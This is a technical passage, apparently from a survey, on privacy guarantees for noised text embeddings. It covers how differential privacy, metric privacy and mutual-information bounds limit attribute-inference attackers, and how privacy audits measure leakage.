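All these figures assume that the attacker sees one noised vector. Suppose the phone has a poor connection and sends the same review ten times, with fresh noise each time. An eavesdropper can average the ten vectors, which leaves the code unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32. If the two groups sit at single points 0.5 apart, the best accuracy rises from 59.9% to Φ(0.25 × √10) = 78.5%. After a hundred releases it would be 99.4%. For the two most distant codes, ten releases raise it from 84.1% to 99.9%.

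Dong and colleagues show that releases with parameters μ₁, μ₂, … have a combined parameter of √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). Ten releases from the example channel therefore have μ = 6.3, which corresponds to an ε of about 46 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding up the ten (ε, δ) guarantees gives a valid but much looser guarantee of ε = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁴.

The phone can avoid this loss by storing the first noised vector and resending it, but this doesn't work when someone writes ten different reviews. Each review has its own guarantee, but an eavesdropper who knows that the same person wrote them can combine the evidence. If the author's age shifts every code by the same 0.5, ten reviews reveal as much about the author's age as ten noisings of one review.

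The same issue arises inside a single message when a system adds noise to each word separately. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a language model's internal vectors before sending them to an untrusted processor. Its basic guarantee covers replacing one token in a prompt. For a whole prompt of n tokens, the privacy parameter is √n times as large, so it is ten times as large for 100 tokens. The paper calls this parameter ε, but it is what Dong and colleagues call μ. The paper's ε = 2 therefore corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is far weaker privacy than an ordinary ε of 2.

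### Why the limit covers future attackers

An attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by denoising the released vector, feeding it to a neural network or searching for the text that produced it. This property is called *post-processing*. Suppose the attacker applies a function g to the vector and gets the answer "over 45". This happens exactly when the vector is in the set that g maps to "over 45", and the definition's inequality already covers every set of vectors. If g is randomized, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of the randomness and therefore on average.

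The limit therefore applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet, including any developed years after the vectors are stolen. It also applies if the encoder leaks, because the proof allows the attacker to know the encoder's weights and the noise distribution. Even a denoiser like DAEI's could not raise an attacker's accuracy above 84.1% on two equal groups in the example channel.

The post-processing property covers only what the attacker computes from the released vector and from knowledge the attacker could have had without that vector. If the phone later sends another noised copy, or if the attacker learns the noise values, the original limit no longer applies.

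### Metric differential privacy

The noise needed to hide the difference between any two reviews can make text embeddings useless. Many text systems therefore use *metric differential privacy*, which weakens the guarantee as the distance d between the inputs grows:

P(Z ∈ T | x) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P(Z ∈ T | x′)

*Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) traces metric differential privacy to location privacy, where a person may want to hide which street they are on but not which country they are in. For embeddings, *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mechanism that adds noise n with density proportional to exp(−ε‖n‖), where ‖n‖ is the noise's straight-line length. This mechanism satisfies metric differential privacy for the straight-line distance between codes.

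If ε = 10, two equally likely codes have these limits:

| Distance between the codes | Exponent | Highest accuracy the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 20 | over 99.9999% |

Small differences are well hidden, and large ones get almost no guaranteed protection. We multiply the metric ε by the greatest distance to get an ordinary ε that covers every pair, as *BRR* (2021) suggests for comparing mechanisms. Codes of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the ordinary ε is twice the metric one. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) uses this conversion and reports that text reconstruction remained poor at a metric ε of 75. The corresponding ordinary ε is 150, which by itself puts almost no limit on an attacker's accuracy.

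The meaning of a metric ε also depends on the units of distance. If a designer multiplies every vector by ten and keeps the same ε, the noise stays the same size while the distances grow tenfold, so the vectors become much easier to tell apart. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) therefore requires any stated ε to be accompanied by the metric and its scale. Some text systems measure distance between word embeddings and others between whole sentences, so even two metric guarantees with the same ε may not be comparable.

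Comparing a metric ε directly with the Gaussian channel's ε can be misleading. Suppose we replace the Gaussian noise in the example channel with the mechanism that Tsai and colleagues describe, keeping a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. The metric ε is then √17, or about 4.1, which is much lower than the Gaussian channel's ε of 10. But the best attacker on the two most distant codes would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than with Gaussian noise.

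Metric privacy can still give a useful limit for an attribute if the groups differ only slightly. Suppose we could pair every older reviewer's code with a younger reviewer's code no more than r away, using each code once. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities would then be at most e^(εr), even if the codes within each group were far apart. With the metric ε of 4.1 and r = 0.5, accuracy on two equal groups could not exceed 88.7%. But the designer would have to show that such a pairing exists for the real population of reviewers.

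## What does a mutual information bound promise?

A mutual information bound limits what an attacker can learn on average, over all reviewers and all draws of the noise, whereas local differential privacy limits how well an attacker can distinguish any two reviews. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the released vector lowers an ideal attacker's average log loss (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, *Bottlenecks CLUB*, 2022). To limit the attacker's accuracy, the designer caps the mutual information and converts the cap into a minimum error rate.

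### From the noise to a cap

The age group can affect the released vector only through the review, and the review only through its code. Each step may lose information about age but can't add any. This rule is the *data-processing inequality*:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ I(f(X); Z)

*Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact formula for the leakage, I(S; Z) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | S). The last term is what the vector reveals about the review to someone who already knows the age group. This term is never negative, so a cap on information about the review also limits what the vector can reveal about any attribute, including ones the designer never considered. In the paper's experiments on photographs of faces and coloured digits, encoders that kept less information about the picture also leaked less about attributes that were not considered in training.

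Gaussian noise supplies the cap through the formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which engineers use to work out how many bits a radio link can carry. The noise is independent of the code, so the information equals the entropy of Z minus the entropy of the noise. For a given average squared length, the normal distribution has the most entropy. If the code has d coordinates and average squared length P, and the noise has standard deviation σ per coordinate, this gives

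I(f(X); Z) ≤ (d/2) · log₂(1 + P/(dσ²))

In the example channel, d = 16, σ = 1 and P is at most 1, so the cap is 8 × log₂(1.0625), or about 0.70 bits. An attacker trying to tell apart two age groups of equal size starts with one bit of uncertainty, so at least 0.30 bits remain after the attacker sees the vector.

This cap uses only the maximum length of the codes, so it holds for any population of reviewers. A designer who knows the population can set P to the average squared distance from the mean code, because shifting every code by the same amount doesn't change the information. If that average is 0.25, the cap falls to 0.18 bits, but it no longer holds for a population whose codes are more spread out.

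### From the cap to an error rate

*Fano's inequality* turns remaining uncertainty into errors. Suppose an attacker guesses an attribute with M values and is wrong at rate t. Someone who has the vector and the attacker's guess needs at most h(t) bits, on average, to learn whether the guess is right, where h(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂(1 − t). If the guess is wrong, at most log₂(M − 1) further bits identify the true value. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed this total:

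H(S | Z) ≤ h(t) + t · log₂(M − 1)

With two groups, the last term is zero. The example channel leaves at least 0.30 bits of uncertainty, so any attacker's error rate is at least 5.3% and its accuracy is at most 94.7%.

The true maximum, from the trade-off curve, is 84.1%. Some of the difference arises because the cap allows more information than any two-valued attribute can share with the vector. Even two equal groups placed at the two most distant codes share only 0.49 bits with the vector, and Fano's inequality gives 88.5% for that amount. The remaining 4.4 points come from the inequality itself.

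*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) works out when Fano's inequality is exact. For an attribute with two values, the attacker must be equally likely to be wrong whichever vector arrives. With more values, every wrong answer must also be equally likely. Randomised response meets this condition, but the first toy system does not. Its best attacker misclassifies 16% of the reviewers who produce z₁ and 36% of those who produce z₂, and its accuracy is 74%, while the inequality allows 76.4%. Gaussian noise doesn't meet the condition either, because the chance of error varies continuously with the vector. The attacker can only guess when the vector is halfway between two groups, but is nearly certain when it is far to either side.

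The same slack appears in the earlier example, where two equal groups have codes at single points 0.5 apart. The mutual information between age group and released vector is about 0.044 bits, so Fano's inequality limits an attacker's accuracy to at most 62%, close to the exact maximum of 59.9%.

The table lists these figures alongside those from differential privacy. The first four rows hold for any encoder whose codes have length at most 1, but the last two apply only to the groups 0.5 apart.

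| Limit on accuracy in the example channel | 2 equally common values | 10 values | 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Trade-off curve and baseline guess | 97.7% | 76.4% | 37.2% |
| Bayes security | 84.1% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| 0.70-bit cap and Fano | 94.7% | 48.8% | 21.7% |
| Groups 0.5 apart: 0.044 bits and Fano | 62% | – | – |
| Groups 0.5 apart: Bayes-optimal attacker | 59.9% | – | – |

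For two groups, Bayes security gives the tightest general limit. For ten or a hundred equally common values, the information cap is much tighter than the others, because 0.70 bits is a small part of the 3.3 or 6.6 bits the attacker needs to identify the value.

The cap is least useful when the attribute is already easy to guess. If 90% of reviewers are under 35, the initial uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so a cap of 0.70 bits rules out nothing. Bayes security still keeps the attacker's accuracy below 97%.

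### Why the cap can grow with dimension

The example channel's cap stays low because the whole code has a fixed maximum length. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) notes, for a model's noised parameters, that the capacity formula never exceeds P/(2σ²) nats, however many coordinates there are. For the example channel, this limit is half a nat, or about 0.72 bits.

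Many encoders instead rescale their output so that each coordinate has a mean square of about 1. The total power then grows with the number of coordinates, and so does the cap. With noise of standard deviation 1, the two conventions give:

| Coordinates | Cap if the whole code has length at most 1 | Cap if each coordinate has mean square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 2 | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
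| 16 | 0.70 bits | 8 bits |
| 768 | 0.72 bits | 384 bits |

Under the second convention, the cap reaches one bit with only two coordinates. A two-valued attribute carries at most one bit, so with more coordinates the cap no longer limits what can leak about it. Bringing the cap for a 768-coordinate code back down to 0.72 bits would require noise of standard deviation 28 in every coordinate.

A loose version of the formula can produce the same growth even when the total length is fixed. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) divides the signal's total power by the noise power in a single coordinate. This gives a valid bound, but for the example channel it would be 8 bits instead of 0.70.

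The margin also shrinks quickly with less noise or more releases. Halving the noise in the example channel raises the cap to 2.6 bits, and sending the same review ten times with fresh noise raises it to 5.6 bits. With half the noise, the trade-off curve still limits accuracy on two equal groups to 97.7%, so noise can still protect privacy when the cap is uninformative.

### What an average hides

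Suppose a phone publishes the reviewer's age group for one review in a thousand, chosen at random, and sends pure noise for the rest. With two equally common age groups, the mutual information is 0.001 bits. Fano's inequality limits an attacker's accuracy to 51.9%, and the best attacker gets 50.05%. Yet if a million people each write one review, about a thousand have their age group exposed with certainty.

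An encoder might fail only on reviews in a rare dialect, exposing the same small community every time, and the average leakage could be just as low. Differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁵ rules out both this system and one that exposes reviews at random, because completely exposing a random one in a thousand reviews requires a δ of at least 0.001, and completely exposing particular reviews every time requires a δ of 1. The example channel can't do either, since every code gets the same noise, but the designer knows this from the noise mechanism and could not have learned it from a mutual information of 0.001 bits.

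Mutual information can even rank two systems in the wrong order for an attacker who has one guess. Xiao and Khisti (2019) give an example in *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms*. The secret is a number made of 20 random bits. The first system publishes the number if it is even and a fixed symbol if it is odd, which reveals 10.5 bits on average. The second system always publishes the last 11 bits, so it reveals slightly more information. Yet the attacker guesses the whole number correctly about half the time from the first system's output, and only one time in 512 from the second's.

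They propose measuring *maximal leakage* instead. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a release can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing any function of the secret. It is about 19 bits for the even-or-odd system and 11 bits for the other, so it ranks the two correctly by risk. It also avoids the slack in Fano's bound for two equal groups, each at a single point. When the points are 0.5 apart, the leakage is log₂(1.197), so the attacker's accuracy can rise from 50% to at most 59.9%, which is exactly what the best attacker achieves.

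### Estimates are not limits

The caps above are proofs that start from a known noise distribution. Papers also report mutual information that a neural network has estimated from samples, and these figures support a different conclusion. The best-known estimator is MINE (mutual information neural estimation). It trains a network T to give high scores to real pairs, such as a vector and its author's age group, and low scores to mismatched ones. It relies on the formula

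I(S; Z) = max over T of { E[T] on real pairs − ln E[e^T] on mismatched pairs }

Every choice of T gives a value no higher than the true information, and only the best possible T reaches it. MINE therefore has the same weakness as a trained attacker. Atashin and colleagues used MINE to measure how much their encoders leaked, so a low estimate in their experiments is not an upper limit. (The guarantee also concerns true averages. An estimate from a small sample can come out too high.)

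*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) tested MINE and other estimators on pairs of images that shared a known amount of information. When raw pictures of handwritten digits shared 5 nats through their brightness, MINE's estimate was wrong by 2.3 nats. On colour photographs that another network had first compressed to 16 numbers, its error never exceeded 0.02 nats. On the uncompressed photographs, MINE and similar estimators failed completely.

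Other kinds of estimator had different faults. On the compressed photographs, a nearest-neighbour method called KSG was almost perfect, but the error of another method, WKL, equalled the true mutual information at every level tested, as it would if WKL always returned zero. One estimator based on diffusion models was wrong by about 4 nats even when the images shared no information. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere.

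*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) is more favorable to neural estimators, but only when the dependence between the variables involves few underlying dimensions, the network is flexible enough to represent that dependence, and there is enough data. An evaluator can't assume that a leak about age meets the first condition, so it makes sense to test the estimator on a planted leak of known size, as with attackers.

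The number of samples also limits the estimate, however good the network is. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution, its answer will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. An event with probability 1/N is missing from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time, but it can dominate the average of e^T in MINE's formula, so a trustworthy bound has to allow for such events even when none appear in the sample. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

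The limit doesn't matter for a two-valued attribute, which can leak at most 0.69 nats (one bit), but it does matter for information about the whole review. With a thousand samples, an estimator can certify at most about 27 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion. In a test on normally distributed data with a true value of 106 nats, MINE estimated 35, even though McAllester and Stratos had tuned it to come as close as possible. Their own method, which estimates two entropies and subtracts one from the other, gave 104. But it can err in either direction, so its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

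### Limits on recovering training data

Fano's inequality and related results also limit what an attacker can learn from a trained model about the records in its training data. This attacker sees the model rather than a vector made from the target's own review, so the published figures don't apply directly to the running case, but we can still derive a bound on the attacker's error from a bound on information in the same way.

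Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, consider an attacker who knows every training record except for one attribute of one person. They start from an upper bound on the mutual information between that attribute and the model. They then search numerically for the smallest error rate that Fano's inequality permits, which gives the attacker's highest possible success rate. They report this success rate as an advantage, which is the gain over the baseline guess divided by the largest possible gain.

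The cap on mutual information can come from *Rényi differential privacy*, a variant of differential privacy that limits an average of the privacy loss instead of its extreme value. At order 1, it limits the KL divergence between the outputs for any two inputs to ε nats, and Guo and colleagues prove that the mutual information is then also at most ε. How well this protects a secret depends on how many values the secret can take. If it is one of ten billion equally likely numbers, an order-1 ε of 11.5 keeps the attacker's success rate below about 53%. If it has only two possible values, the same cap on mutual information allows a success rate of 100%.

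In the example channel, the order-1 ε is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, which is too large to limit what an attacker can learn about age group. Guo and colleagues also prove a tighter cap for Gaussian noise. For two equally common values at the most distant codes, this cap is 0.82 bits, which limits accuracy to 97.2%. That is still weaker than the 94.7% limit from channel capacity.

They tested their method on the warfarin attack by adding noise to the dosing model's parameters. At a noise level that left the model useful, the bound limited the attacker's advantage to about 0.1, or a success rate of at most about 43% against a baseline of 36.7%. All three attacks they ran stayed below this limit. They also trained GPT-2 on a sentence containing one secret token out of 50,256. At an order-1 ε of 6, the limit on the advantage was close to 0.5, and their attack's advantage was far lower. They suspect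 that most of the gap comes from the general conversion from ε to mutual information.

Fano's inequality counts a guess of 49 as wrong when the true age is 50. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, a paper from October 2026, instead limit how close an attacker can get. If the target has m coordinates and differential entropy h (the entropy of a continuous variable), and the release reveals at most γ bits about it, then apart from a small correction for rounding in the data,

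expected squared error ≥ (m/2πe) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

Each bit an attacker learns about a normally distributed quantity can at best halve the attacker's typical error. Suppose reviewers' ages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years. An attacker with no vector would typically be wrong by 15 years, and one who learned 0.70 bits would still typically be wrong by at least 9.2 years.

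The same 0.70 bits help less when the attacker tries to reconstruct the whole code. If the code had 16 independent, normally distributed coordinates and an average squared length of 1, the attacker could reduce the typical error by at most 3%, but could still guess the sign of each coordinate correctly 57.8% of the time.

Bourne and Allison apply their bound to DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence on every update and adds noise. They can calculate γ before training from the noise and the share of records used at each step. They estimate the entropy of the data from a sample and use a lower confidence limit, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence. The bound allows for an attacker who knows all the other records and sees every noisy update.

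They report an attacker's smallest possible error as a fraction of the error of someone who never sees the model. At ε = 8, this fraction was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four sets of images. On the face photographs, it was 0.51 at ε = 16. The model trained at that setting was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy protection. An ε of 16 alone would put almost no limit on how well an attacker could choose between two candidate pictures.

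The bound is still loose, mainly because Bourne and Allison divide each image into blocks and assume that all the leaked information could concern any one block. Correcting for this would raise the fraction by 0.10 to 0.33. The bound is also an average over the population of images, so an attacker may reconstruct a particular person's photograph more accurately than the bound suggests.

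## Why do attacks usually find less than the bound allows?

The example channel's guarantee of ε = 10 allows an attacker to be right 99.995% of the time, but an attacker guessing reviewers' ages from the released vectors might not reach 60%. Gaps like this are common. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, found a "huge gap" between the privacy loss guaranteed by differential privacy for trained models and the loss that attacks could measure. The gap has several causes, which we can separate by changing one thing at a time.

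### Splitting the gap

Suppose reviewers fall into two age groups of equal size, and one coordinate of each code depends only on the age group, taking two values 0.5 apart. The other 15 coordinates depend on the review's topic, which is unrelated to age. Clipping, which shortens long codes, allows two codes to be up to 2 apart, but no two real reviews have codes more than 1.2 apart. An attacker collects vectors from 100 reviewers of known age, averages the vectors in each group, and assigns each new vector to the group with the nearer average. The evaluator tests this attacker on 1,000 other reviewers.

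| What the figure describes | Accuracy | Why it is lower than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Any system with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | 99.995% | – |
| This noise, on the two most distant codes the clipping allows | 84.1% | ε and δ describe the noise loosely |
| This noise, on the two most distant codes of real reviews | 72.6% | Real codes don't fill the space the clipping allows |
| The best possible attacker guessing age | 59.9% | The age groups are closer together than the two most distant reviews |
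| The attacker trained on 100 people | about 55% | The attacker has learned the averages imperfectly |
| The lower end of its 95% interval | about 52% | The test sample is finite |

A better attacker could close the gap between 55% and 59.9%, but not the other 40 points. A larger test would bring the last two rows together. The designer can remove the drop from 99.995% to 84.1% by reporting μ instead of a single pair of ε and δ, as Gomez and colleagues recommend. The drops to 72.6% and then 59.9% come from the codes and the reviewers, which the guarantee leaves out by design.

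### Noise on the codes of tweets

Maheshwari and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on real text. Their method, FEDERATE, combines Laplace noise with an in-training adversary. In one experiment, the encoder was trained to predict the sentiment of tweets. The sensitive attribute was a race label that marked each author as a speaker of African American English or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, so keeping information about race helped the encoder predict sentiment. The test data were balanced, so the baseline accuracy for guessing the race label was 50%.

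They then trained a new two-layer attacker on the finished codes:

| Protection | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.6% |
| In-training adversary only | 88.1% |
| Noise only | 66.3% |
| Noise and in-training adversary | 61.7% |

Adversarial training alone gave no protection against the new attacker, but noise alone cut the attacker's accuracy by 20 points. It is less clear whether adding the adversary to the noise helped. The last two results had standard deviations of 3.6 and 5.1 points over five seeds, so the difference could be chance. On short biographies, where the attacker guessed gender, adding the adversary lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 56.9%, with much less variation between seeds. On descriptions of celebrity photographs, accuracy was higher with the adversary (65.5%) than without it (59.0%).

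Those figures come from runs that Maheshwari and colleagues selected for accuracy and fairness, with FEDERATE's ε anywhere between 8 and 20. Their appendix gives the attacker's accuracy on the tweets at fixed values of ε, which we can set beside the limit e^ε/(1 + e^ε):

| ε | Highest accuracy ε allows | Noise only | Noise and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 60.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 65.6% | 60.6% |
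| 12 | 99.9994% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| 14 | 99.99992% | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 67.7% | 62.0% |

With noise alone, leakage mostly rises with ε, as expected. When the adversary is added, leakage is lowest at ε = 12, so differences between training runs probably matter more than ε in this range. The limits are all too high to be reassuring, and by themselves they give no reason to think that a stronger attacker would stay near 60%.

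The best possible attacker may still be much closer to 60% than to 99.97%. At ε = 8 the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.25 in every coordinate, and the sensitivity is an L1 distance of 2. Take two codes exactly that far apart. If they differ in only one coordinate, the best attacker can tell them apart with accuracy

1 − ½e^(−ε/2) = 99.1%

If the same total difference is spread evenly over 16 coordinates, the best accuracy is about 83%. Over 300 coordinates it is about 59%, because each coordinate then differs by less than 0.007, which is much smaller than the noise. All three pairs differ by the full sensitivity and have the same ε. An encoder that spreads information over hundreds of coordinates could therefore leak much less than its ε allows. But training with noise also encourages an encoder to concentrate the information it needs in a few coordinates, where the noise obscures it less,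 and race could end up in those coordinates too. Finding out which happened would require examining the codes.

### The distance the noise has to cover

Designers clip or rescale codes because an encoder's raw output may have no maximum length, and without a maximum no finite amount of noise gives a guarantee. If the chosen maximum is much larger than the distances between real codes, the stated ε is higher than it needs to be. In the running example, the designer could use public reviews to find the average code, centre the clipping there and reduce its radius from 1 to 0.6. The sensitivity would fall from 2 to 1.2, and the same noise would give an ε of 5.4 instead of 10. Clipping would change any code that lies outside the smaller sphere, which might make the sentiment predictions a little worse.

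*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) publishes noisy sums of text embeddings. Noise scaled to the worst possible embedding would make those sums useless, so the method scales the noise to a smaller distance that the data should exceed only with very low probability, and adds that probability to δ. This narrows the gap between the bound and what attacks find, but the guarantee depends on estimating that probability correctly.

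Other definitions let the designer choose how much weight to give the worst case. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses Rényi differential privacy for this reason, since raising its order makes the bound depend less on the average privacy loss and more on the maximum.

An attack on one attribute can also become less successful while the general guarantee becomes weaker. Tsai and colleagues learn which coordinates carry a chosen kind of information, such as names or illnesses, then add more noise to those coordinates and less to the rest. Attackers recovered less of the chosen information than they did with other private methods. But a coordinate with almost no noise is exposed to anyone looking for other information. Measured by straight-line distance, the exponent in the metric guarantee could be up to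 1,000 times as large as with evenly spread noise.

### Turning error rates into a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit avoids averaging over real people. The auditor picks two inputs, x and x′, runs each through the system many times and tries to tell which one produced each released vector. Let TPR be the share of vectors from x that the attack correctly assigns to x, and FPR the share of vectors from x′ that it wrongly assigns to x. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

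ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

*Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2023) applies this to local mechanisms. To allow for chance, it uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the TPR and the upper end of one for the FPR.

An audit of this kind approaches the true ε if the auditor uses the right pair of inputs and enough runs, according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025). For the example channel, the right pair is two codes of length 1 that point in opposite directions. An auditor who can submit only real reviews, with codes at most 1.2 apart, would not find an ε above 5.4 even with unlimited runs. Feeding that pair of codes directly into the step that adds the noise is therefore better.

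The decision rule matters as much as the inputs. On the two opposite codes, the most accurate rule assigns each vector to the nearer code. Its TPR is 84.1% and its FPR is 15.9%, which gives a lower bound of only ln(0.841/0.159) = 1.67, although the true ε is 10. A stricter rule, which assigns a vector to x only if it lies far out on x's side, gives a higher bound. To reach a bound of 10, the rule would have to assign to x about 3 in 100,000 of the vectors from x and about one in a billion of those from x′. Observing even a few of those errors would take billions of runs. With a million runs of each input, the auditor could expect to certify an ε of about 6.5.

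An auditor who is willing to assume that the noise is Gaussian can take a shortcut and compute ε from the attack's accuracy. With 10,000 runs of each input, the nearer-code rule's accuracy would be 84.1%, give or take half a percentage point. The lower end of that interval implies a μ of at least 1.96, which corresponds to an ε of about 9.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for audits, similarly offers a conversion through the trade-off curve, because an earlier method was not tight for Gaussian noise when δ was above zero. For audits of model training, *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) fits a Gaussian model to the attack's raw scores instead of reducing each one to a yes or no. The shortcut depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If a bug made the noise fail in rare cases, the nearer-code rule's accuracy would hardly change, and neither would the estimated ε.

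Without such an assumption, the number of runs limits how large a lower bound on ε any audit can establish. Arcolezi and Gambs calculate that an attack that makes no mistakes in 10,000 trials shows, with 99% confidence, only that ε is at least 7.42. With a million trials, the limit rises to about 12. The true ε could then be 15 or 15,000, and a perfect attack would still give a result of about 12.

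### Audits of local mechanisms

Arcolezi and Gambs audited 14 local mechanisms for collecting statistics such as the most popular answer to a survey question. The audit measured an ε close to the theoretical value for randomised response, but a much lower one for most of the others. At a theoretical ε of 2, the measured value was within a factor of two for several mechanisms and too low by nearly a factor of four for one.

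That mechanism was binary local hashing. Each person picks a random function that sorts all possible answers into two halves, then reports the function and a noisy version of the half that contains their answer. The audit found an ε below 1 even when the claimed value was much higher. Arcolezi and Gambs attribute this to the information lost in the sorting.

The attack seems to me the better explanation once we write out the test. It picked at random from all the answers in the reported half, so it was usually wrong. An auditor who wants to distinguish only two answers, v and v′, can do much better by answering "v" only when the function puts them in different halves and the report matches v's half. If the function separates them half the time, the two rates are

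TPR = ½ · e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and FPR = ½ · 1/(1 + e^ε)

The ratio of the two probabilities is exactly e^ε, so the guarantee is tight. When Arcolezi and Gambs turned off the noise, which makes the true ε infinite, their attack still measured an ε below 1 with two halves.

*KV-Auditor* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2025) compares the distributions of outputs directly, without an attacker. It audits mechanisms that report a key and a value, such as an app and the time someone spends on it, using the most extreme values allowed as inputs. The bound for randomised response on the keys was again tight. For another mechanism with a claimed ε of 6, the audit found an ε between 0.8 and 2.7, depending on how many dummy entries the mechanism mixed in with the real ones. The dummies make real entries harder to distinguish, which the general proof does not account for.

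Counting outputs requires many samples when there are many possible outputs. A report of b bits has 2^b patterns, most of them rare, and Xu and colleagues estimate that a reliable result for long reports typically needs more than 100 million reports. They also offer a version that needs fewer because it looks at only two bits, but it misses leakage that depends on how the other bits are related. Noised vectors have infinitely many possible values, so an auditor has to reduce each vector to a score or sort the vectors into regions before counting.

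Choosing inputs is harder for text. In the survey mechanisms, noise affects all answers alike, so almost any pair is suitable. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues explain in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) that two texts may differ greatly or hardly at all, and that these differences can survive the noise. They audited six mechanisms that rewrite a text privately, two of which add noise to an embedding and then decode it. The attacker saw the rewritten text and tried to pick its source from a set of candidates. For their main results, they chose candidates that differed widely in meaning, because such candidates make the source easier to identify and reveal more leakage.

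They found that mechanisms with the same stated ε could leak very different amounts. In one example at ε = 1,000, one mechanism returned a customer's message almost word for word, while another returned a string of unrelated words. Their attackers matched texts using a language model's judgement or the distance between embeddings. Neither attacker was trained on the mechanism's own output, so one that was might find more.

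*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) shows how much an audit can underestimate ε when it uses natural inputs. In the system it studies, people's devices compare their texts with a shared list of 8,192 candidate texts and vote for the nearest ones in embedding space. The system adds noise to the vote totals, so its guarantee isn't local, but the auditor's problem is similar. The auditor tries to detect whether one known person took part, and may replace 64 candidates with texts designed to attract that person's votes. The theoretical ε was 1.695.

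| What the auditor used | ε found, Yelp reviews | ε found, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A real person and the original list | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| A real person and selected paraphrases of their texts | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| An invented person whose texts are random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

Real people's texts resemble other people's, so their votes overlap. Random strings attract hardly any other votes, so the invented person stands out. The random strings test the guarantee, while the paraphrases better indicate what an attacker could learn about an ordinary user.

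### What natural data can show

Sometimes the auditor can't add anything artificial to the training data. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this situation, designed for models trained on examples with secret labels, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement. After training, the auditor shows the attacker each example with either its real label or a substitute drawn from another model's predictions. The attacker uses the trained model to decide whether the label is real, and may decline to answer when unsure. The audit works as long as the attacker couldn't spot the substitutes without the trained model.

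They tested four private training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Claimed ε | ε found across the four methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43–0.90 |
| 10 | 1.86–2.22 |
| No protection | 2.13–2.53 |

The last row is a positive control, with no protection. The audit found barely more leakage there than at ε = 10, so a result of about 2 could come from either setting. The figures are clearly lower at ε = 1, which suggests that the stronger protection had an effect.

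Kalemaj and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low ceiling. The attacker sees the finished model but not the training steps, the theoretical ε may be loose, and their conversion from correct guesses to ε loses accuracy at high values. Natural labels probably contribute too. If a photograph plainly shows a cat, the substitute label will usually also be "cat", so the attacker has nothing to detect. An attack that requires some examples to be left out of training gave similar results, so using natural data was not the main problem. The same audit was tight for ε between 1 and 4 on randomised response with a million artificial examples.

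### An ε of 21,000

So far the attacks have found much less than the bounds allow, and for some systems a better attacker would still have found little. The history of noise on text embeddings is a reason not to assume this of every system. Noise of 0.01 per coordinate largely defeated the reconstruction attack Vec2Text but guaranteed almost no privacy, which was clear even without a new attack.

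Embeddings of length 1 can be 2 apart, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 gives μ = 2/0.01 = 200. The logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability densities under the two inputs is normally distributed, with mean μ²/2 = 20,000 and standard deviation μ = 200. A bound that covers all but about one case in 100,000 must be 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an ε of about 21,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

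Most pairs of texts are closer than that, but the noise hides only very small differences:

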